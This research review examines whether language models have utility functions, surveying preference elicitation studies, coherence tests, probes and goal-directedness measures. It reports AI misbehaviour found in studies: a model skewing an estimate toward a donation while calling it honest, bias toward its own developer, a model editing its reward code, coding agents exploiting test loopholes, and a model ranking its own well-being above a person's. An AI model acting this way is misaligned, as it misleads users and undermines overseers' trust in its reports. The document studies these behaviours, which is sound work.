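These figures probably overstate how uniform the field is. Smart and colleagues collected papers that cite four well-known ones, mostly about training on human feedback, so preferences were bound to be common. They report around 85% overall agreement between their annotators, but the average in their own table is about 70%. Agreement was 75% on whether a paper defines values and 53% on whether its account of values is thin or thick. The finding that many papers never explain what they mean by values is plausible, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

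Smart and colleagues draw on anthropology and think values get their meaning from particular cultures and situations. Edelman and colleagues want a formal structure that a machine can reason with. These aims may conflict, since a structure general enough to work everywhere has to leave out some of the local detail that anthropologists consider essential. Smart and colleagues do not offer a method for training an assistant, so it is hard to tell how serious the conflict would be in practice.

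### The case for keeping the number

A defender of numerical preferences can start by pointing out that the assistant, like the taxi at its junction, has to choose. A long reply to the patient gives up brevity for detail, whether or not anyone has specified how much brevity the added detail is worth. Refusing to compare the two leaves the trade-off to chance or to habits the assistant picked up in training. Asking the patient is also an action, and it takes her time.

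A number also makes the trade-off public. If a hospital says it counts one missed warning as heavily as twenty rude replies, patients can object to that ratio much more easily than they could object to a general commitment to care and accuracy.

Richer accounts of value also have to guide choices. In the model Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, weighing values still ends in a decision, and a utility function may describe those decisions, as it may for the kitchen robot with separate scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept much of this. They say a full list of comparisons would be enormous and give little guidance in new situations, and that reward functions are useful because they are compact. They think a single score suits narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a journey, where people readily weigh cost against quality or time against comfort.

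The argument from necessity is sound, but it does not prove that an assistant needs one fixed rate for the trade-offs in all its conversations. The assistant can settle each trade-off as it arises, and it can leave some to the user, who then sets the rate.

The argument about openness works for numbers that people have chosen and published. A reward model's score, however, is the output of a network with perhaps billions of parameters. Anyone with access can see that an answer scored 2.1, but not how much of that score was for kindness. To get the benefit of explicit numbers, developers need to say what the numbers are for.

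### Constitutions and rubrics

Developers now write down more of what they want from an assistant. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and developers then train it on the revisions. This stage has a training loss but no score for how good an answer is. In the next stage, a model compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices train a preference model that supplies the reward. The principles have replaced many of the human raters, but the preference model still turns the comparisons into a numerical reward.

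Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It said Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave and whose instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI first released the document in 2024, partly as guidance for the people who create and rate training data. In these uses, a judge relies on the text to evaluate answers, and the resulting judgments are still used in training.

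Unlike a score, text can include reasons and exceptions, and people outside the company can read it and argue with it. Edelman and colleagues object that text has too little structure to ensure that a model applies it sensibly. For example, a moderator with a rule against slurs may ban members of a minority who use a slur about themselves, and developers have to patch the rule after each failure. Publishing principles also doesn't establish that a model follows them. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models for its archive because of Anthropic's claims about Constitutional AI, which nobody had independently evaluated.

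A rubric makes scoring explicit by listing criteria with points for each. A person or a model checks which criteria an answer meets and adds up the points. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) tests medical answers this way, with criteria written by physicians and a language model as the judge. Developers can also use this kind of total as a reward in training.

Suppose a clinic gives the blood test answers 3 points for kindness, 4 for detail and 2 for brevity. The table also shows the totals if brevity is worth 5.

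| Answer | Meets | Total if brevity is worth 2 | Total if brevity is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | kindness, brevity | 5 | 8 |
| B | detail, brevity | 6 | 9 |
| C | kindness, detail | 7 | 7 |

The cycle is gone because the clinic has chosen how much each quality counts. Dina, who wants short answers above all, can see that C won because brevity was worth only 2 points, and she can ask the clinic to change that number. Emil and Farah can object if it does.

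## Language models asked to choose between outcomes, and whether they have utility functions

The reward models and rubrics that developers use to train a chat assistant are separate from the assistant, but the trained assistant might also have something like a utility function of its own. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) looked for one in 23 language models by asking them to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty.

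People who say that a model has a utility function may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that we can give each outcome a score and predict most of the model's choices from the scores. A stronger claim is that something inside the model represents how good an outcome is and helps to produce the choice. The strongest is that the model acts to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly, even when nobody is asking it to choose. The first two claims can be true without the third, just as a dog show judge can score poodles above terriers without trying to increase the number of poodles.

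### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open models, with between half a billion and 405 billion parameters, and five proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each prompt, they described two outcomes, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allowed only the answer A or B. They usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options and combined the answers.

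There were 500 outcomes, which make 124,750 pairs. Instead of asking about all of them, a program kept choosing pairs whose estimated utilities were close and whose outcomes had not come up often. The researchers then fitted a random-utility model, in which the utility of each outcome *x* varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

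P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(k) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below k. If a horse has an average utility of 1.0 and a kayak 0.4, and both variances are 0.5, the model picks the horse Φ(0.6), or about 73%, of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately in larger models. Larger models were also more decisive and had fewer cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if each choice were made by tossing a coin.

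To test the expected-utility property, Mazeika and colleagues included lotteries among the options. Suppose the fitted utilities are 1.2 for $100 and −0.4 for $0. An even chance of each should have a utility of 0.4, so if the utility fitted from the model's choices is 0.3, the error is 0.1. The average error was smaller for models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This was also true when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" should be the average utility of the possible winners, weighted by those probabilities.

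An "emergent utility function" is a set of scores fitted to a model's choices. Nobody programmed the scores, and they describe the choices of larger models better. The lottery result is the most impressive. The scores get their scale from how reliably a model chooses one outcome over another, which need not match how it weighs risks, but in larger models the two roughly agreed.

### Ten lives for one

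The most widely quoted results concern how models trade one good against another. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of N units of a good with the curve

U(N) = *a* ln N + *b*

and worked out how much of one good has the same utility as a given amount of another. GPT-4o appeared willing to give up about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It also appeared to value its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

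These ratios are sensitive to small errors. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of the difference in *b* divided by *a*. If *a* is 0.5, a difference of 1.15 in *b* gives ten lives for one, and a difference of 1.5 gives twenty. A slight but consistent preference in the answers can therefore look like a shocking difference in how much the model values lives in each country.

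Some of the preference for lives in certain countries may come from the question format. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes a retest with the same countries, using rating scales instead of a choice between A and B. A four-point scale without a neutral answer produced a hierarchy of countries. When a fifth point let the model value the lives equally, the scores were more uniform.

Mazeika and colleagues had partly anticipated the problem. They noticed that some models answer A whichever option is listed first, and argued that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. GPT-4o always answered A when offered $3,000 or a car, but it consistently took $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Combining the answers from both orders turns "always A" into an even split, which made the utilities fit much better.

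However, an even split could also reflect a gap in the model's preferences, like the trader's between Lisbon and her parents. If GPT-4o still answered A in both orders with $3,100 on offer, indifference would be a poor explanation.

Changes of wording had less effect. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and put the questions inside long software logs, and the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same.

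### Harder tests of coherence

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences extend to new cases. They wrote seven versions of each outcome they took from the original set, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model with coherent preferences should choose a more desirable version at least as often as a less desirable one.

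The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the model's rate of choosing the outcome never fell from one version to the next.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, which counts against the idea that coherence simply grows with scale. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models but not GLM-4.5. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they nearly always chose the better one, so they could distinguish the two.

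The measure can be too strict or too lenient. It counts one small dip among seven versions as a failure, even if the overall trend is clearly upward, as it usually was. But a model that ignored the improvements and always chose the other statement would score 100%, because its rate would never fall. Opus 4.6 had the highest score in the study, and its curves were notably flat.

Chawla, Thompson and Young challenged the idea of a single ranking in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026). They asked seven open models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If a model has one ranking and every option has the same kind of random noise, then a model that picks *x* over *y* 63% of the time and *y* over *z* 84% of the time must pick *x* over *z* at least 84% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than chance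 allows, even with the wording and order of options held fixed.

This doesn't directly refute the model Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because that model lets the utilities of some outcomes be noisier than others. If the utilities of *x*, *y* and *z* have averages of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 8, 1 and 0, the model gives 63% and 84% for the first two choices but only 76% for the third. But the model cannot produce a true cycle, and Chawla and colleagues found some. In one dilemma about a runaway car, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

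They suggest that a model may switch between several consistent rankings, as if Dina, Emil and Farah took turns to answer. A mixture of rankings often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did. On the moral dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of almost five rankings, and Gemma 4 31B needed one. But OLMo 3 7B also needed almost five for city populations, where only one order is correct, so extra rankings can evidently represent several ways of being wrong as well as several sets of values.

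### Looking inside the network

Even if a utility function fitted a model's choices perfectly, this would not show that the model computes with utilities. The lookup table for noughts and crosses, for example, chooses perfectly but stores only moves.

Mazeika and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by training linear probes, which are simple formulas that calculate a quantity from a network's internal activity. The probes estimated each outcome's utility from the network's activity when it was given a description of that outcome alone. In larger models, these estimates predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The information is therefore present before the model compares two options, as we would expect if it computes with utilities.

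But a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. A stronger test would alter the internal quantity and check whether the model's choices changed to match. Mazeika and colleagues changed the preferences of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, by training it on the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This shows that developers can change such choices, but the training adjusted the whole network to give different answers, so the result doesn't isolate a utility inside the model.

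The researchers also tested whether models value some outcomes as means to others. Their scenarios included situations that make a good outcome more likely, as hard work does for promotion. The larger the model, the more closely its utilities matched the values a planner would assign. The match disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely. They took this as further evidence that models value means for the sake of ends. But hard work and promotion often appear together in text, so a model could learn to rate both highly without planning.

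### Does a preferred outcome make a model try harder?

To test the strongest claim, Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. These questions don't limit the model to picking A or B, but it is still only stating a choice.

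In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work for the outcomes they prefer. They first repeated the original procedure on seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, so the basic finding replicated well.

They then asked each model to write an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation for a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Three language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was on offer. The table shows how often the judges preferred the entry written for a top-third outcome, excluding ties.

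| Comparison | Wins for the first condition |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to make an effort or not | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

A preferred outcome made no detectable difference, and offering one was no better than offering nothing. This result is informative because the other comparisons show that the models could write better and that the judges would notice. However, the last row shows that models wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful, so a described outcome can affect their work. Zhou and Ackerman had picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid.

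Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found that models' values also influence their answers in other situations. In one test, a user asks how many spots there are on all living giraffes, and adds that a good cause will get a donation if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold. Most models' estimates leaned towards the side that would trigger the donation. In one run, the donation required an estimate below 40 million. In the summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning, the estimate fell from 54 million to 48 million, then 41 million and finally 36 million. The summary still described the estimate as honest.

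Claude models gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, their developer, than when the user was considering OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias. In an exploratory test, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

These results are compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's because the two studies tested different situations. The estimate alone determines where the donation goes, whereas a better essay only improves the odds of winning a competition. Betley and colleagues do not claim that models pursue the same values in other situations.

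In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models had to do the task they chose. They picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. As in the 2025 study, more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 sometimes passed up the more productive option in a letter-reading task. In both experiments the choice had a consequence for the model, though the researchers still set up the choice.

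Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared language models' answers to 15 standard questionnaires with their play in three games about shared resources. The preferences measured by the questionnaires did not consistently predict how a language model played. A behavioural model fitted to play in one game helped to predict play in the others. Its utility function covered the player's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The behavioural model also allowed for short-sighted planning, random lapses and a tendency to repeat the last move, because ignoring these could lead a researcher to mistake poor planning for selfishness.

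### Training by reward and wanting reward

In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that a model trained by reinforcement learning does not necessarily want reward. Training uses reward to adjust the network's parameters, so that the computations that led to high reward become more likely to run again. The result may be a habit, a liking for tidy code or a wish to please the user, and none of these requires the model to have any concept of reward. AIXI is different because Hutter defined it as an agent that maximises reward.

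Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the gap in experiments on goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game, and rewarded it for reaching a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often avoided the obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the right-hand end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in training, so training had given the agent no reason to prefer the coin.

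Later evidence from language models is more mixed. Wang and colleagues point out that developers often reward models for doing tedious work, but the models avoid it. This suggests that preferences do not simply copy the reward, although the researchers could only guess at what the companies had rewarded. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks with exploitable scores, then gave it the chance to edit the code that computed its reward. The model edited the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, so training can produce behaviour that looks like reward-seeking, though it was rare in that experiment.

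Levine says a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance. Without one, the best approach is to do what Langosco and colleagues did and separate the agent's possible goals. For example, if a coding agent has been rewarded for passing tests, researchers can give it a task where passing the tests and helping the user require different actions.

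### Tests of goal-directedness

Changing a system's environment can also help test whether it pursues a goal at all. In Levine's example, a thermostat keeps a room warm until someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater. It then responds to cold by making the room colder. A system that kept the room warm after such changes would need to track the effects of its actions.

Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that if an agent does nearly as well as possible across a large enough set of changes to its environment, and is told about each change, we can work out from its choices an approximate causal model of everything that matters to its utility. The theorem assumes that we already know the utility. Without further assumptions, we cannot work out both an agent's goals and its beliefs from its behaviour alone. A language model that favours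 one country's lives may value them more, or it may believe something different about the situation in the prompt.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, proposes a numerical test based on how much a utility function helps us predict an agent. Suppose an agent chooses one of four actions, and the utility function gives 1 to the first and 0 to the others. We look for the best prediction among policies that choose better actions more often. If the agent takes the first action 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, its score is

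0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.1 − ln 0.25 ≈ 0.45

An agent that chose at random would score 0, and one that always took the first action would score ln 4, or about 1.39. We can write a utility function to match whatever an agent does, as Shah did for his twitching robot, so the test uses only utility functions over outcomes that the researcher named beforehand.

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt and colleagues measured a model's abilities on small tasks, estimated how well it would do on a larger task if it used those abilities fully, and compared the estimate with its actual performance. Most models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic fell short, and encouragement made only a moderate difference. The test concerns goals that the user supplies, so a model could do well on it and still make no effort to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly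 in a questionnaire.

### An agent that makes its preferred observations come true

Instead of a utility function, active inference gives the agent a goal distribution over observations, *g*. According to Levine's account, the agent picks the policy with the lowest value of

Σ E[−log g(x)] − Σ I(z; x)

The sums run over time, *x* is an observation, and *z* is the hidden state of the world. The first term is the expected surprise, measured against what the agent wants to see. The second is the information the agent expects each observation to give about the hidden state.

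A utility that depends only on observations and adds up over time can be converted directly into a goal distribution. Suppose a chat assistant gets a utility of 2 for each pleased user and 0 for each displeased one. Raising e to each utility gives 7.39 and 1, and dividing each by their total gives goal probabilities of 0.88 for a pleased user and 0.12 for a displeased one. Their logarithms, −0.13 and −2.13, still differ by 2, so minimising the first term is the same as maximising expected utility.

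The second term changes what the agent does. Suppose a user is equally likely to prefer short or long answers. A medium answer pleases either kind of user 60% of the time, so the assistant can't learn the user's preference from their reaction. It can learn this by giving a short answer, which pleases only users who prefer short ones.

If the user has two questions, a utility maximiser that plans ahead starts with a short answer. It expects a utility of 1 from the first question and, having learned what the user likes, 2 from the second, for a total of 3, compared with 2.4 for two medium answers. The active predictor makes the same choice by considering only the first answer. The short answer has an expected surprise of 1.13 and provides 0.69 of information, for a score of 0.43. The medium answer scores 0.93, and lower is better.

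If the user has only one question, the agent can't use the information later. The utility maximiser then gives the medium answer, but the active predictor still gives the short one. The information term can therefore make an agent experiment when it should not.

A utility can't be translated into a distribution over observations if it depends on the user's actual condition rather than on what the assistant observes. The goal distribution also has to be separate from the agent's ordinary predictions, because an agent that sought only observations it expected would find somewhere dark and quiet and stay there.

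Predicting the next word, which language models learn first, is different from acting to bring about a preferred observation. To tell the two descriptions apart, researchers could offer a model information it will have no chance to use and see whether it gives up anything to get it.

### How useful is the approximation?

Expected-utility maximisation is a good approximation for predicting which of two described outcomes a current model will choose, if the researcher has already seen the model's answers to similar questions. It is much less reliable for new versions of the same outcomes, and Zhou and Ackerman's experiment suggests that it is almost useless for predicting how hard a model will work.

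A utility function can still help predict behaviour if we fit it to behaviour, as Abels and colleagues did. Even the crude assumption that a coding agent maximises its test score would have predicted many of the loopholes that o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol exploited. A utility function fitted to their answers about kayaks and poverty probably would not have predicted those loopholes.

Tarsney's results about power assume an agent that maximises one utility function across all the situations it might reach, including ones where it could gain control over others. Experiments have not shown that present models do this, but they cannot rule it out for future models, since several studies found that preferences become more consistent as models become more capable.
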